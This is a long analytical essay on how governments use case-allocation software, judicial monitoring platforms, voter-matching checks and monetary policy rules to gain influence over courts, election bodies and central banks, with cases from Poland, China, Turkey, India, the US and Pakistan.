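EU law may not offer a clear answer on panels that managers choose. In the Daka case in August 2025, the Court of Justice accepted a largely discretionary way of sending judges to sit temporarily in another chamber, even though the judges had not consented and could not challenge the transfer in court, according to Filipek. His *Decline of Judicial Independence Standards in EU Law* calls the ruling a disturbing point in the EU's protection of judges. The ruling concerned temporary postings, not panels in ordinary courts, but it suggests that the Court would tolerate a fair amount of managerial choice.

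### What Rowicz decided

The Court of Justice ruled on SLPS itself in case C-159/25, Rowicz (a fictitious name). The case began with two appeals over late payments, according to CADE. The Warsaw regional court was the last court that could hear them, and it doubted whether its own bench was lawful.

The college of the regional court, an administrative body, had released the original judge from the cases, and SLPS had drawn a replacement. The judges who wrote to the EU court in Luxembourg said that the college had acted arbitrarily. Polish rules allow a change of panel only if the existing one cannot hear the case or faces a lasting obstacle, and in their view neither condition applied.

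They listed six circumstances and asked whether a bench formed in this way was still an independent tribunal. They cited the arbitrary release and the ministry's control of a program that nobody could check, and argued that uneven workloads delayed some cases and so discriminated against the parties. They also argued that the proceedings might be invalid and that a judge could not challenge the college's decision in court.

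Earlier EU rulings on Poland had mostly concerned how judges got their posts, but Rowicz raised the question of how they get their cases. EU Law Radar thinks the most relevant precedent is W.Ż. (C-487/19), a 2021 judgment in which the Court held that an order by a single judge at last instance is void if the judge's appointment clearly breached fundamental rules and gave people reasonable doubt about the judge's independence. If the same test applied to case allocation, a litigant would need only reasonable doubt, which a secret program can easily create, rather than proof that anyone had tampered with the draw.

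In a non-binding opinion of 19 March 2026, Advocate General Spielmann took a narrower approach. He accepted a random draw with safeguards but objected to withdrawing cases from a judge without criteria or reasons, even if the judge consents. He did not directly say whether the source code may be kept secret, so whether secrecy matters would depend on what counts as a safeguard.

He also thought that the judge concerned did not need a personal right to sue, provided that the parties could contest the allocation within their own case or the court could examine it without being asked. This condition is important in Poland. The Court of Justice's *Wyrok Trybunału (czwarta izba) z dnia 14 listopada 2024 r* (2024) concerned a Polish rule that barred parties from relying on breaches of the allocation rules in an appeal. Wachowiec and Kalisz's interviewees disagreed about whether any remedy existed: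 the lawyer said there was none, while a judge thought a litigant could raise the matter on appeal but knew of nobody who had tried.

According to Rzeczpospolita, the Court accepted the bench as independent on 15 October 2026, even though the judge concerned had no remedy against the reallocation. In the ruling, the judge had asked to give up the cases, whereas the Warsaw court's questions described the release as arbitrary. Both could be true, since a judge can ask to be released and a college can agree without legal grounds. Even in that case, Spielmann would have objected to the legislation.

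The Court demands transparent rules that exclude interference. The ministry can argue that its 46 pages already make the rules transparent, but a litigant can reply that they do not exclude interference, because nobody outside the ministry could tell whether an official had run a draw twice. Polish courts will probably have to settle this dispute, and they may also have to decide what happens when a college takes cases from a judge who wanted to keep them.

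## What happens when the state uses software to supervise judges?

The Polish dispute is about software that picks a judge for a case. Courts in China also use software to monitor what judges do once they have a case, including how far a draft judgment departs from earlier ones. Because those courts have never been independent of the Chinese Communist Party, their experience shows how a state can tighten central control over judges it already supervised, not how a court loses its independence. Turkey is closer to Hungary and Poland, because its constitution promises independent courts while its justice ministry runs the computer system they use.

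### Why China built "smart courts"

China's digital courts, which it calls "smart courts", do most of their work on online platforms, with software that recommends, drafts and monitors. Stern, Liebman and colleagues (2021), in *Automating Fairness?*, wrote that in about five years Chinese courts had come to lead the world in using automated analysis to monitor judges and standardise rulings. But they thought the common picture of China as a model of digital authoritarianism was too simple, because the data were incomplete and many of the algorithms were untested.

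China's official aim in using software to supervise judges is consistency. During the reforms of 2014 to 2017, the Supreme People's Court promoted "similar judgments for similar cases" and hoped to achieve it with AI, according to The Diplomat (2019). Two of its judges explained in 2020 that the public complained about different judgments in similar cases, according to China Justice Observer, which is a reasonable complaint in any country.

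Court leaders also worried about losing control of sensitive cases, a motive that *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice* (Papagianneas, 2023) traces through official court reports. Court presidents and division heads used to sign off on junior judges' rulings in important cases, an opaque practice that bred corruption. From 2015 the top court took this power away, made judges answerable for life for their cases and ordered courts to record every intervention. Judges gained real autonomy, but court leaders became afraid to supervise them at all, in case it counted as illegal interference.

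The new platforms gave supervisors an approved way to step in. This restored some of the control over judges that an earlier reform had taken away, but their interventions leave a record.

### From a draft judgment to an alert

*Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) describes Faxin 2.0, a national platform that the top court has backed since 2020 and that connects to courts' case systems. When a county court judge drafts a sentence for theft, for example, it shows her similar past cases and the usual range of sentences. If her draft departs materially from the recommendation, the system warns her, records the warning under her account and may alert her superiors. It also logs each search she makes and each suggestion she accepts or overrides, and these logs feed performance dashboards.

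Judges can still depart from the pattern, but it takes more work. *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity* (Luo, 2026) reports from fieldwork that they must first justify deviations to their court's leadership. A provincial high court described the change as moving "from person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person".

Whoever decides which cases count as similar has a good deal of influence over the result. Suppose five comparable thieves got 8, 10, 12, 14 and 16 months. If an editor leaves out the two most lenient rulings as anomalies, the middle sentence rises from 12 months to 14, and a judge who wants to give 10 months would have to go outside the range. According to Luo, internal court authorities, rather than the law, often define what is similar. The top court also runs a Case Database of 4,338 edited cases, and its reference cases need the court's approval, according to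 the Supreme People's Court Monitor. Lim and Akdemir write that officials screen such court databases for errors, anomalies and politically sensitive content.

Other platforms look for sensitive cases. Chinese rules list four types that court leaders should supervise:

- group disputes that may threaten social stability
- difficult cases with a large social impact
- cases that may conflict with earlier rulings of the same or a higher court
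- cases in which someone has accused the judge of misconduct

In Jiangxi province, an AI system screens each new file and sends certain types of cases to a court leader. The intermediate court in Yibin, Sichuan, uses a simpler decision tree with lists of criteria. The court's rules also cover lawsuits in which one party is a government department of the same rank as the court, so the software flags some of the cases in which a judge most needs protection from local officials.

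The leader then picks a measure from a list, such as reading the file or attending the hearing. Yibin's rules also allow the leader to replace the judge "when necessary", according to Papagianneas's summary. Leaders may not change a ruling themselves, and must take any objection to a meeting of judges or a committee. The Yibin platform records when leaders ignore an alert, and it can pass a sensitive case up to the next court. If a judge misses a deadline, the platform can freeze the case until a leader releases it.

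The logging is the best argument for these platforms. A local official who once settled a case by speaking privately to the court president now has to worry about a permanent record. But in this system, legitimate intervention includes bringing a ruling into line with Party policy, and the platforms make that easier.

In November 2024, China's top court introduced its own large language model, also called Faxin. *AI for China's Courts* (Sprick 2026) reports that the model's marketing promises a "correct political orientation". It also cites an official report that in 2023 more than 97 percent of Chinese courts used software that automatically suggests similar cases, and 91 percent used sentencing tools. These figures count courts, so they don't show how often judges read the suggestions.

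### How much do judges follow it?

Chen reports in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* that the top court said in 2022 that AI had a role in every verdict and had cut judges' workload by more than a third. The Jiangxi court was less positive in its own report, admitting that some local courts were not diligent about using the platform and that few of their staff knew it well. Trial judges are also invited to reply through the platform when a higher court reverses them, but few dared to object, and the higher judges were annoyed when they did.

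Leaders can also avoid having their interventions recorded, because a platform logs only the conversations that take place on it. Papagianneas cites surveys of courts in which leaders avoided registering their interventions, lawful or not. They have enough power over judges' careers to discourage anyone from recording an intervention.

China's top court has published "guiding cases" since 2011 and tells lower courts to follow them where they fit, but judges often ignore them. By the end of 2022, more than half of the country's courts had never cited one. Judges also rely on guiding cases without citing them, which makes their true influence hard to measure. The formal duty to follow precedent is therefore fairly weak, and the pressure to conform comes from the evaluation system. According to Lim and Akdemir, that system counts how many cases a judge closes, how often higher courts reverse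 her and how consistent she is with those courts' guidance. They infer, plausibly, that conformity may become "a rational career strategy", but they do not measure how many judges have changed a ruling because of an alert.

The best figures come from criminal cases in Shanghai, where prosecutors and judges use a system known as "206". Wanqiang Wu and Xifen Lin, writing in the European Chinese Law Research Hub's *Smart Courts, Smart Governance Series*, used exclusive data from the city's prosecution service. They found that cases with AI support took 23 percent less time, and that judges accepted 75.8 percent of the sentences prosecutors proposed with AI support, compared with 65.6 percent of the others.

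The time saved looks like a real benefit, though prosecutors may have used the system more in simple cases. The higher acceptance rate could mean that the proposals were better, or that judges and prosecutors agreed because they were looking at similar recommendations. Wu and Lin found that prosecutors who saw the system's number first had great difficulty departing from it, even when the facts justified a different sentence. Prosecutors may also show the prediction to defendants when negotiating a guilty plea, so it can affect the outcome before a judge has seen the file. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know it was used.

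A court in Shenzhen began using a language model to write judicial opinions. *How do judges use large language models?* (Liu and Li, 2025) found that the judges made an initial decision, the model drafted reasons for it, and the judges revised the draft. A judge who has already decided is less exposed to the model's suggestions. But judges at a court in Jiangsu told Luo that their platform offered "multiple-choice justice", with little room to add their own views.

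Shenzhen's judges may also find this order of work hard to keep up. They handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before, according to the South China Morning Post. That is about three cases per working day, which leaves a judge little time to revise the model's reasoning, let alone reconsider her first view. Dozens more Chinese cities are due to get the system.

The top court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must keep an "assistive" role and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026). But bearing sole responsibility may make a judge more likely to follow the software's recommendation, because if she departs from it and a higher court reverses her, the log will show that she was warned.

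Chinese courts once put most of their judgments online, but the share fell sharply from about 2021, and courts in some places published fewer than a tenth of their rulings in suits against the government. Lawyers may no longer have the cases they need to check whether the software's recommended range reflects what courts do.

### UYAP, the Turkish ministry's court network

Turkey's National Judiciary Informatics System, known as UYAP, dates from around 2000. The Ministry of Justice built it and still runs it. Judges and prosecutors do their daily work in it, lawyers file documents through it, and it exchanges data with other state registers.

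In a city with many courts of the same type, UYAP also assigns each new lawsuit to one of them, using a fixed-rule points system meant to even out their workloads. Many of these courts have a single judge, so the choice of court is also the choice of judge. As with SLPS in Poland, a litigant has to trust the settings and the ministry that maintains them.

But the Turkish government has had easier ways to influence who decides a case. In 2014 parliament created criminal peace judges, who rule on arrests, searches and the blocking of websites. The Venice Commission objected in 2017 that people could appeal a peace judge's decision only to another peace judge, within a small and closed group.

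The Council of Judges and Prosecutors chooses the peace judges. Since a 2017 constitutional referendum it has had thirteen members: the justice minister, who chairs it, the deputy minister, four members appointed by the president and seven elected by parliament. The council appoints, promotes, transfers and disciplines judges, so it can replace a judge after UYAP has assigned the case. Ekrem İmamoğlu, then mayor of Istanbul, was convicted in December 2022, some months after a new judge took over his trial. Opposition politicians allege that the council made the change for political reasons.

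The council's inspectors can examine a judge's files through UYAP, and its promotion rules take account of how many cases a judge closes and how appeal courts rule on them. Since 2019 the courts have given litigants a target time for their case. Most countries keep statistics on their judges, so none of this is sinister in itself.

The evidence that Turkey has punished judges is much stronger than the evidence that it used court data to find them. Within a day of the attempted coup in July 2016, the council had suspended more than 2,700 judges and prosecutors. Johannes Hahn, then the EU's enlargement commissioner, said it looked as if someone had prepared the lists in advance, but he did not show that they came from UYAP. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, in *Turan and Others v. Turkey*, that the detention of 427 judges and prosecutors had been unlawful. The court based its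 ruling on the rules for arresting judges and made no finding about the computer system.

In another case, an Istanbul court acquitted the philanthropist Osman Kavala and others in February 2020 over the Gezi Park protests of 2013. The European Court of Human Rights had found two months earlier that Turkey had detained Kavala to silence him. President Erdoğan criticised the acquittal, and the council, which needed no software to notice the ruling, opened an investigation into the three judges.

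### Who watches, and what does deviation cost?

| | China | Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the software | The top court and provincial or local courts, under Party leadership | The Ministry of Justice |
| Who sees data on a judge | Her court's leaders and higher courts | The ministry, as operator, and the council's inspectors |
| Who sets targets | The court hierarchy | The ministry for case times, the council for promotion |
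| What deviation can cost | An alert, a justification to superiors, perhaps a worse evaluation | Investigation, transfer or slower promotion, at the council's discretion |

The Chinese system reaches routine cases, which Turkey's council could not follow one by one. An alert is a minor burden, but a judge may receive one in any theft or contract case. The Turkish method is cruder and works on the few cases that politicians care about, where the council already gives the government most of what it needs.

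Satterthwaite makes a common recommendation, that the judicial branch must be responsible for adopting any technology that might affect judges' decisions. China formally meets this condition, because the top court and the courts below it commission the platforms, but those courts use the platforms to watch their own judges. Control by the judiciary protects individual judges only if the judiciary's leaders are independent too. A lack of independence at the top was also the problem with Hungary's National Judicial Office.

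Turkey's government plans more AI for the courts in its judicial reform strategy for 2025 to 2029. Tools that transcribe hearings or find precedents could save judges time without revealing much about the judges themselves. But if UYAP begins to recommend outcomes and record which judges depart from them, those records will be in a system that the justice minister's staff maintain, and the minister chairs the body that decides on judges' careers.

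## Can automated voter checks weaken an election body?

Election bodies mostly use software to check voters, whereas Chinese and Turkish court software collects data on judges. The voter checks compare the electoral roll with death registers, immigration files or an older roll, and most apply fixed rules without AI. They usually have a legitimate purpose, because every roll comes to include people who have died or moved. But whoever writes the rules and chooses the records controls the checks.

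### How a valid voter gets flagged

A matching program checks whether two records belong to the same person. A shared identity number is the best guide, but many rolls lack one, so programs compare names and birth dates instead and can mistake two people for one. If 5,000 voters share a name and their birth dates are spread evenly over 60 years, around 570 of their roughly 12.5 million possible pairs will share a birth date by chance.

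Programs also miss true matches when a clerk or scanner has recorded one person's name in two ways. Even a correct match can mislead if the other database is out of date. An immigration file may still list someone as a foreigner ten years after she became a citizen.

Small error rates matter because voter rolls are large. If a program wrongly flags 1 percent of 10 million valid voters, 100,000 people must prove their right to vote. If the roll also contains 2,000 ineligible people and the program flags all of them, its list has 102,000 names, 98 percent of them valid voters. A politician could easily present that list as evidence of mass fraud.

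The damage from a faulty automated check depends on who has to act when it flags a voter. If officials must review each flag before doing anything, the errors mostly waste their time. If the voter must answer a letter or lose her registration, eligible voters can be removed because they work away from home, can't find their papers or never got the letter.

### West Bengal's "logical discrepancies"

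In June 2025 India's Election Commission, the constitutional body that runs national and state elections, began a Special Intensive Revision of the voter rolls in the state of Bihar. That autumn it extended the revision to twelve more states and territories, including West Bengal, which borders Bangladesh and was due to hold a state election in spring 2026. The Trinamool Congress governed West Bengal and opposed the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which governs India.

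The roll did need cleaning. West Bengal's last such revision was in 2002, and officials found 2.42 million dead people still registered. The economist Debraj Ray calculates in *SIR and the BJP's Bengal Majority* (2026) that this is about five and a half years' worth of deaths.

Voters first had to show that they or a relative had been on the old roll. Only about 3 percent could not. The Commission then switched on a second check, midway through the exercise, for people who had passed the first. According to The Reporters' Collective, an Indian investigative newsroom, the program flagged a "logical discrepancy" in any of these cases:

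- more than six voters had named the same ancestor on the old roll
- the age gap between voter and parent was under 15 or over 45 years
- a grandparent was less than 40 years older than the voter
- a relative's name did not match the old entry
- the voter's gender did not fit the name

The checks are fixed rules that a spreadsheet could apply, although The Straits Times (2026) called the tool AI-based. The errors probably came from an earlier step, when the Commission scanned paper rolls, most of them in Bengali, and used software to turn the names into English. A senior official told the newsroom that nobody had tested the quality of the scans. Members of the Oraon tribal community often spell their surname "Xalxo", but The Reporters' Collective found that the software rendered the Bengali as "Khalkho" and flagged the difference. It also flagged people listed as Chattopadhyay on one roll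 and Chatterjee on the other.

The table combines the newsroom's count of flagged voters with Ray's account of the official figures.

| Stage of the West Bengal revision | Voters (millions) |
|---|---|
| Roll in October 2025 | 76.64 |
| Dropped after house visits as dead, moved, absent or registered twice | 5.82 |
| Flagged for logical discrepancies, mid-December 2025 | 13.1 |
| Held back for adjudication, February 2026 | 6.01 |
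| Restored after adjudication | 3.25 |
| Deleted after adjudication | 2.72 |
| Roll on polling day | 67.70 |

The Wire gave other counts of the flagged voters, first 16.3 million and later 13.4 million. In Madhya Pradesh, which the BJP governs, the same software flagged 23.5 million people, or 41 percent of voters. That looks more like bad engineering than an attempt to target one opponent.

### The button that disappeared

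Indian law gives the decision on each voter to an Electoral Registration Officer in the constituency. In January 2026, reporters from The Reporters' Collective watched some of these officers use ERONET, the Commission's roll-management software. One officer found that the button for approving voters with mismatched names, which had been available that morning, was gone. The software now let him only delete the voter or forward the file to the district's chief administrator.

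Later updates required approval from observers, officials picked by the state's chief electoral officer. Under the Commission's original order, observers were to check a sample of 250 forms, but now they could block any voter. The reporters found no written order explaining how observers should decide. District staff wrote their own checklists, and one data-entry worker cleared 300 to 350 cases a day using notes she had written with colleagues.

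This is direct evidence that a software update can move a legal power without any change in the law. But the power moved to more senior officials within the Commission, not to a minister. A central government agency built ERONET, but a private company, Tata Consultancy Services, has operated the current version since 2023. The Commission also had some reason to want a second look, because registration officers are government employees on loan to it, and the West Bengal government had its own interest in the roll.

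The Commission told the Supreme Court that there was "no automated generation of notices" and that officers signed each notice after considering it. Two officers told the newsroom that they and a few deputies signed 4,000 to 5,000 a day. If five people share 4,000 notices over an eight-hour day, they have 36 seconds for each one. Officials could in theory drop trivial mismatches, but one booth-level officer said he sent out every notice, even though he knows the local voters, because he would not risk a mistake.

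The Commission already knew that matching software makes mistakes. In November 2025 it had told the Supreme Court that an older machine-learning program for finding duplicate registrations gave variable results and flagged many entries that were not duplicates. It had stopped using the program after 2023. The Reporters' Collective thinks dropping it was a mistake too. Local officers cannot see other states' rolls, so only a computer search can find a migrant worker registered in two places, and the newsroom's own search in Bihar found duplicates that it then confirmed on the ground. It argues for using software and having someone verify the results, as the Commission's 2023 manual required.

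### How close is the Commission to the government?

Executive capture would also require government influence over the Commission. Until 2023 the government effectively chose the commissioners alone. In March of that year the Supreme Court ordered that a committee of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice select them until parliament passed a law. In December parliament passed one that replaced the chief justice with a cabinet minister chosen by the prime minister, which gave the government two of the three votes. The law is no worse than the old practice, but it removed the safeguard the court had just introduced.

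Gyanesh Kumar became chief election commissioner in February 2025 under the new law. He promoted the digital check of the old rolls as a relief for voters because it would shift the burden of proof "from the citizens to the database". But on 10 December 2025 the home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament that his party meant to use the revision to "detect, delete and deport", according to Article 14's *In West Bengal, Errors, Opacity & A Skew Against Muslim Voters*. The remark shows what the governing party hoped to get from the revision, though it doesn't show that ministers gave the Commission instructions, and no document has surfaced that does.

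Alt News, an Indian fact-checking site, digitised the records of almost 1.3 million voters in six constituencies and found that 42.2 percent of Muslim voters were under adjudication, compared with 3.5 percent of Hindus. These constituencies have an unusually large Muslim population, so the rates may not hold for the whole state. The rules could produce such a gap unintentionally, because Muslim names have many accepted short forms ("Md" for Mohammed, "Sk" for Sheikh) and the limit of six descendants per ancestor flags large families. Still, the Commission could have seen the pattern in its own data before it sent the notices.

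The Commission rejects the accusation of bias. In a December 2025 affidavit, it called claims of large-scale deletion "false" and "fabricated", according to The Daily Star's *Voter deletion allegations 'false'*.

### Judges decide after the vote

The software did not delete anyone by itself. In February 2026 judicial officers took over the six million unresolved cases and removed 2.72 million voters. The Supreme Court had 19 appeal tribunals set up but declined to let people vote while their appeals were pending.

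The tribunals have mostly found for the voters. Chatterjee's *West Bengal SIR* reports official figures, obtained by an opposition member of parliament, for decisions up to 7 August. The voter ended up on the roll in 75,443 appeals and off it in 7,339, a success rate of 91 percent. None of the people restored this way had been able to vote in the election. The first cases heard may have been unusually strong, but if tribunals eventually restore even half that share of the 2.72 million, more than a million eligible people will have missed the election.

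Excluded voters filed 2.2 million of the 3.8 million appeals, and the rest challenge people whom officials left on the roll. At the tribunals' pace up to August, the excluded voters' appeals alone would take about ten years. According to Roy's *West Bengal SIR*, the Supreme Court told the tribunals on 23 November 2026 to hear those appeals first and ordered the Commission to add more tribunals.

The court has upheld the revision in general. On 27 May 2026 it ruled that the Commission had the power to carry out the Bihar revision and that its methods were proportionate, partly because of safeguards the court had added during the hearings. It also held that the Commission may look into citizenship for electoral purposes but cannot settle it, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Supreme Court backs Bihar SIR exercise*. But the Commission had not used logical discrepancies in Bihar. On 28 October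 Justice Joymalya Bagchi said that the court had allowed them in West Bengal only as an interim arrangement and had not decided whether they were legal, according to Krishnan's *Logical discrepancy but illogical interim orders?*. By then, West Bengal had elected its parliament and changed its government.

The BJP won 207 of the 294 seats in May, its first victory in the state. Trinamool says the deletions cost it 31 seats. Ray tested the claim by assuming that everyone deleted after adjudication would have voted, and voted for the runner-up in their seat. The BJP would then have lost 26 seats and kept 181, still a majority. If the people whom officials had marked as absent or moved are counted the same way, the BJP loses 69 seats in total and falls ten short of a majority. Ray thinks this second result depends on an indefensible assumption, since no large group of voters turns out in full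 and votes the same way. On more neutral assumptions, the BJP keeps its majority by more than thirty seats. Ray says the finding is politically unwelcome to him, which makes it somewhat more credible.

In some individual seats, however, adjudication removed more voters than the winning margin. In Rajarhat New Town, the BJP won by 316 votes after adjudication had removed 24,132 voters. The Commission points out that Trinamool also won 21 seats by margins smaller than the number of adjudicated deletions, according to Jain's *Wrong To Say SIR Adjudicated Deletions Led To Trinamool Loss* (2026).

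The software clearly gave the Commission's leadership power over individual voters that the law had placed with local officers. If the government can influence that leadership through appointments, it now has influence over a much more powerful body. The government's influence over the leadership is still an inference from how commissioners are appointed.

### Washington's citizenship database

The United States has no national election body to capture, because the states run elections and mostly leave the work to counties. But the federal government has a record of who is a citizen, which the states lack.

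The US immigration agency runs SAVE (Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements), a service built to check whether immigrants qualify for public benefits. States could also use it to check voters, but they had to look people up one at a time with an immigration number. In spring 2025 the Department of Homeland Security, working with the efficiency team DOGE, linked SAVE to Social Security records. The department also made the service free for states and let them upload whole lists of voters. The system matches databases by number and needs no AI.

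The main weakness is outdated data. Social Security records often do not change when an immigrant becomes a citizen. The Social Security Administration's inspector general estimated in 2006 that about 3.3 million people listed as non-citizens had since been naturalised.

By early 2026, states had run about 49.5 million registrations through SAVE, and the department had referred roughly 10,000 for investigation, or 0.02 percent. Texas checked more than 18 million voters and flagged 2,724. These rates are far below both the 1 percent in the example above and West Bengal's 17 percent. But a large share of the flags were wrong. In Travis County, Texas, about a quarter of the people flagged had already shown proof of citizenship to the state's driving-licence office. In Boone County, Missouri, the clerk found that more than half of those flagged were citizens.

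SAVE puts few eligible voters at risk, but an official who treats a flag as proof will often be wrong. Texas gives flagged voters 30 days to send proof of citizenship before the county cancels their registration, so a citizen who is busy or away can lose her vote because of an outdated record. The figures also weaken the main reason for expanding SAVE, since very few noncitizens appear to be registered.

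A 1993 federal law gives some protection by barring states from systematically removing voters from the rolls in the last 90 days before a federal election. For the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, that period began on 5 August. How far the rule covers suspected non-citizens is disputed. In October 2024, days before the presidential election, the Supreme Court let Virginia continue a programme that had removed about 1,600 of them, without giving reasons.

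### Orders and lawsuits

President Trump went further in an executive order of 25 March 2025. He told the Election Assistance Commission, a small bipartisan agency that maintains the national voter registration form, to require documents proving citizenship. Congress gave the agency four members, no more than two from either party, and required three votes for it to act, so that neither party could control it. A federal judge in Washington, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, blocked that part of the order in April and made the block permanent in October. She held that the Constitution leaves election rules to the states and Congress and gives the president no power to change them.

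Trump's order threatened the agency's independence without using software. In other provisions, he told Homeland Security and DOGE to compare state voter lists with federal immigration records.

From May 2025 the Justice Department asked most states for their full voter rolls, including driving-licence numbers and partial Social Security numbers, and it sued more than twenty that refused. It said it was enforcing federal laws that require states to keep accurate rolls. There is a reasonable argument for a national comparison, since no state can see on its own who is registered in another, the same gap the Reporters' Collective found in India. But states can compare rolls among themselves, as many do through a shared non-profit organisation, without sending a copy to a department that answers to one candidate's party.

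Judges dismissed the suits against California, Oregon and Michigan in January and February 2026, and the department appealed. Trump appointed the Michigan judge, Hala Jarbou, so the rulings do not simply follow party lines. Several Republican-led states handed over their rolls voluntarily.

A state that shares its voter list still decides whom to remove. Federal officials can only send back a list of names, and a county clerk can check each one, as the clerk in Boone County did. Federal officials would gain control if states had to act on the federal list, or if counties had too few staff to question it. West Bengal's registration officers also had the legal power to reject flags, but not enough time to use it.

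### Pakistan's Election Commission refuses

Pakistan's 2021 dispute was over machines that record and count votes, which involved neither AI nor voter matching. Prime Minister Imran Khan's government wanted electronic voting at the next general election, and its science ministry developed a prototype. Khan argued that machines would end the accusations of rigging that follow almost every Pakistani election. His opponents had made such accusations in 2018, when the state identity-card agency's software for sending results from polling stations broke down on the night Khan won.

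In September 2021, the Election Commission of Pakistan sent a Senate committee 37 written objections to the plan for voting machines. It said there was too little time to buy and test the machines, that someone could alter their software, and that they might not keep votes secret. It also said the machines would do nothing about vote-buying or the misuse of state resources. These objections were about whether the plan suited its stated purpose, which is similar to what the EU court considered when it reviewed Hungary's retirement age for judges.

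The government responded by attacking the Commission. One minister, Azam Swati, accused it of taking bribes and said that such institutions should be set on fire. He later apologised. In November parliament passed the law anyway, by 221 votes to 203. The Commission still had to run the election, so the government could not introduce the machines without its cooperation, and the Commission formed committees to study the matter. Khan lost a confidence vote in April 2022, and two months later the new majority replaced the requirement with pilot projects.

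The Commission could hold out partly because the prime minister must consult the leader of the opposition on appointments to it, and a parliamentary committee drawn equally from both sides settles disagreements. The Commission was also lucky that the government fell before it could make the Commission give in.

An election body that resists one government can still be partial. Pakistan voted on paper in February 2024, the results came in late, and Khan's party accused the same Commission of falsifying them. Many Pakistani voters rely on symbols to read the ballot, and the Commission had already taken away the party's symbol, a cricket bat.

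## Could efficiency or automation be used against a central bank?

Pakistan's Election Commission could resist voting machines because ministers needed its cooperation. A government that wants lower interest rates likewise needs the cooperation of an independent central bank, unless it replaces the people who set the rate or replaces their judgment with a formula. Economists were discussing such formulas long before AI existed. Recent American attempts to replace central bank officials did not involve automation, and relied instead on complaints about the cost of a building and an accusation about mortgages.

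Lower interest rates usually create jobs fairly soon and raise inflation later, so a government facing an election gains from a cut that the country may regret. If people expect such cuts, they raise prices and wages in advance, and the country gets the inflation without the jobs. Legislatures therefore leave decisions on interest rates to officials with long terms. In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts traces the American version of this arrangement to the Revolutionary War, when Congress had printed so much money that its currency was nearly worthless and handed the job to a bank whose directors answered to private shareholders.

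### A computer instead of the Federal Reserve

The economist Milton Friedman often suggested replacing the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, with a computer, whose task would have been simple. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), he proposed a law requiring the stock of money to grow at a fixed rate, somewhere between 3 and 5 percent a year, whatever was happening in the economy. He thought officials who tried to respond to events usually made things worse.

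Friedman disliked independent central banks because they gave a few people great power with few checks. But he did not want to give the president that power either. His rule would have bound the president as firmly as the Fed, so a president could not have ordered extra money before an election.

The difficulty was deciding what to count as money. In the early 1980s American banks began offering new kinds of account, and the link between the usual measures of money and spending broke down. A computer would have kept applying the old definition until somebody changed it, and whoever could change it would have had much of the power Friedman wanted to abolish. He told the Financial Times in 2003 that targeting the quantity of money had not been a success.

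### Taylor's formula and its settings

In 1993 the Stanford economist John Taylor published a formula that closely matched the Fed's recent decisions. It is still the usual benchmark:

interest rate = inflation + 0.5 × output gap + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 2

All the figures are percentages. The output gap is how far production is above or below the level the economy can sustain. The 2 in brackets is the inflation target. The last 2 is the neutral real rate, meaning the inflation-adjusted interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy.

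If inflation is 3 percent and output is 1 percent above its sustainable level, the formula gives 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 2, or 6 percent. Anyone can check that, so the rule is far easier to verify than the Polish draw of judges. But the formula has parameters too, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Settings, with inflation at 3% | Interest rate |
|---|---|
| Taylor's settings, output 1% above its sustainable level | 6.0% |
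| Neutral real rate of 0.5% instead of 2% | 4.5% |
| Inflation target of 3% instead of 2% | 5.5% |
| Output estimated at 1% below its sustainable level instead of 1% above | 5.0% |
| All three changes | 3.0% |

Respectable economists could defend any of these changes. Fed officials' projections implied a neutral rate of about 0.5 percent for several years before 2024, and some economists favour a 3 percent inflation target. Nobody can observe the output gap directly, and statisticians often revise estimates of it years later. A person who could choose the neutral rate, the inflation target and the output gap estimate could halve the interest rate without breaking the rule.

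Even so, a published formula would restrain a government. In the summer of 2025 President Trump said the interest rate should be about 1 percent, when consumer prices were 2.7 percent higher than a year earlier. With no output gap and the lower neutral rate, the formula gives about 3.5 percent. To get 1 percent, he would have had to change the formula publicly.

Argentina adopted a much stricter rule in 1991, when a law fixed the peso at one US dollar and required the central bank to back its money with reserves. Governments could no longer print money to cover their deficits, and very high inflation ended. The peg lasted until January 2002, when Congress abandoned it during a banking crisis. Such a rule protects a central bank as long as changing the rule is harder than changing the officials. If a finance minister could edit Taylor's formula by regulation, as Poland's justice minister can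 edit the rules for drawing judges, the minister would control interest rates without dismissing anyone.

### The 2015 "modernization" bill

In November 2015 the Republican-controlled US House of Representatives passed the Fed Oversight Reform and Modernization Act by 241 votes to 185. Despite its name, the bill required no new technology. It would have made the Fed write down a rule for setting interest rates, explain how the rule differed from Taylor's original formula, and send it to Congress within 48 hours of a policy meeting. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit office, would have checked whether the Fed was complying. If it wasn't, the office would have reviewed the Fed's policy and the Fed's chair would have had to testify.

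The Fed could have chosen its own settings and departed from its rule when conditions changed. Taylor supported legislation of this kind, and there is a good argument for it, since a public rule makes it easier to see when a central bank is doing a president a favour. Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, objected that outsiders reviewing each decision as it happened would bring short-term political pressure into the meetings.

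The bill would have moved influence to Congress and its auditors, and the president would have gained little. The Obama White House opposed it, and the Senate never voted on it. The idea of auditing the Fed's policy also had support on the left, including from Senator Bernie Sanders. Since 2017 the Fed has published the results of several monetary policy rules in its reports to Congress. A sincere reformer should be able to accept this milder alternative, which gives the public a benchmark without giving anyone a new power to enforce it.

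### The renovation of the Fed's headquarters

The Trump administration's efficiency complaint was about two office buildings in Washington. According to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), the cost of renovating them rose from $1.3 billion to $2.4 billion after 2020. Jerome Powell, then the Fed chair, asked the inspector general to investigate in July 2025, as criticism grew in Congress and Trump pressed him to cut interest rates.

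On 9 January 2026 the Justice Department served the Fed with grand jury subpoenas about the renovation and Powell's testimony on it to a Senate committee. Two days later, in his *Statement from Federal Reserve Chair Jerome H. Powell* (2026), he called those grounds "pretexts". He said the threat of criminal charges was a consequence of the Fed setting interest rates based on its own assessment instead of "following the preferences of the President".

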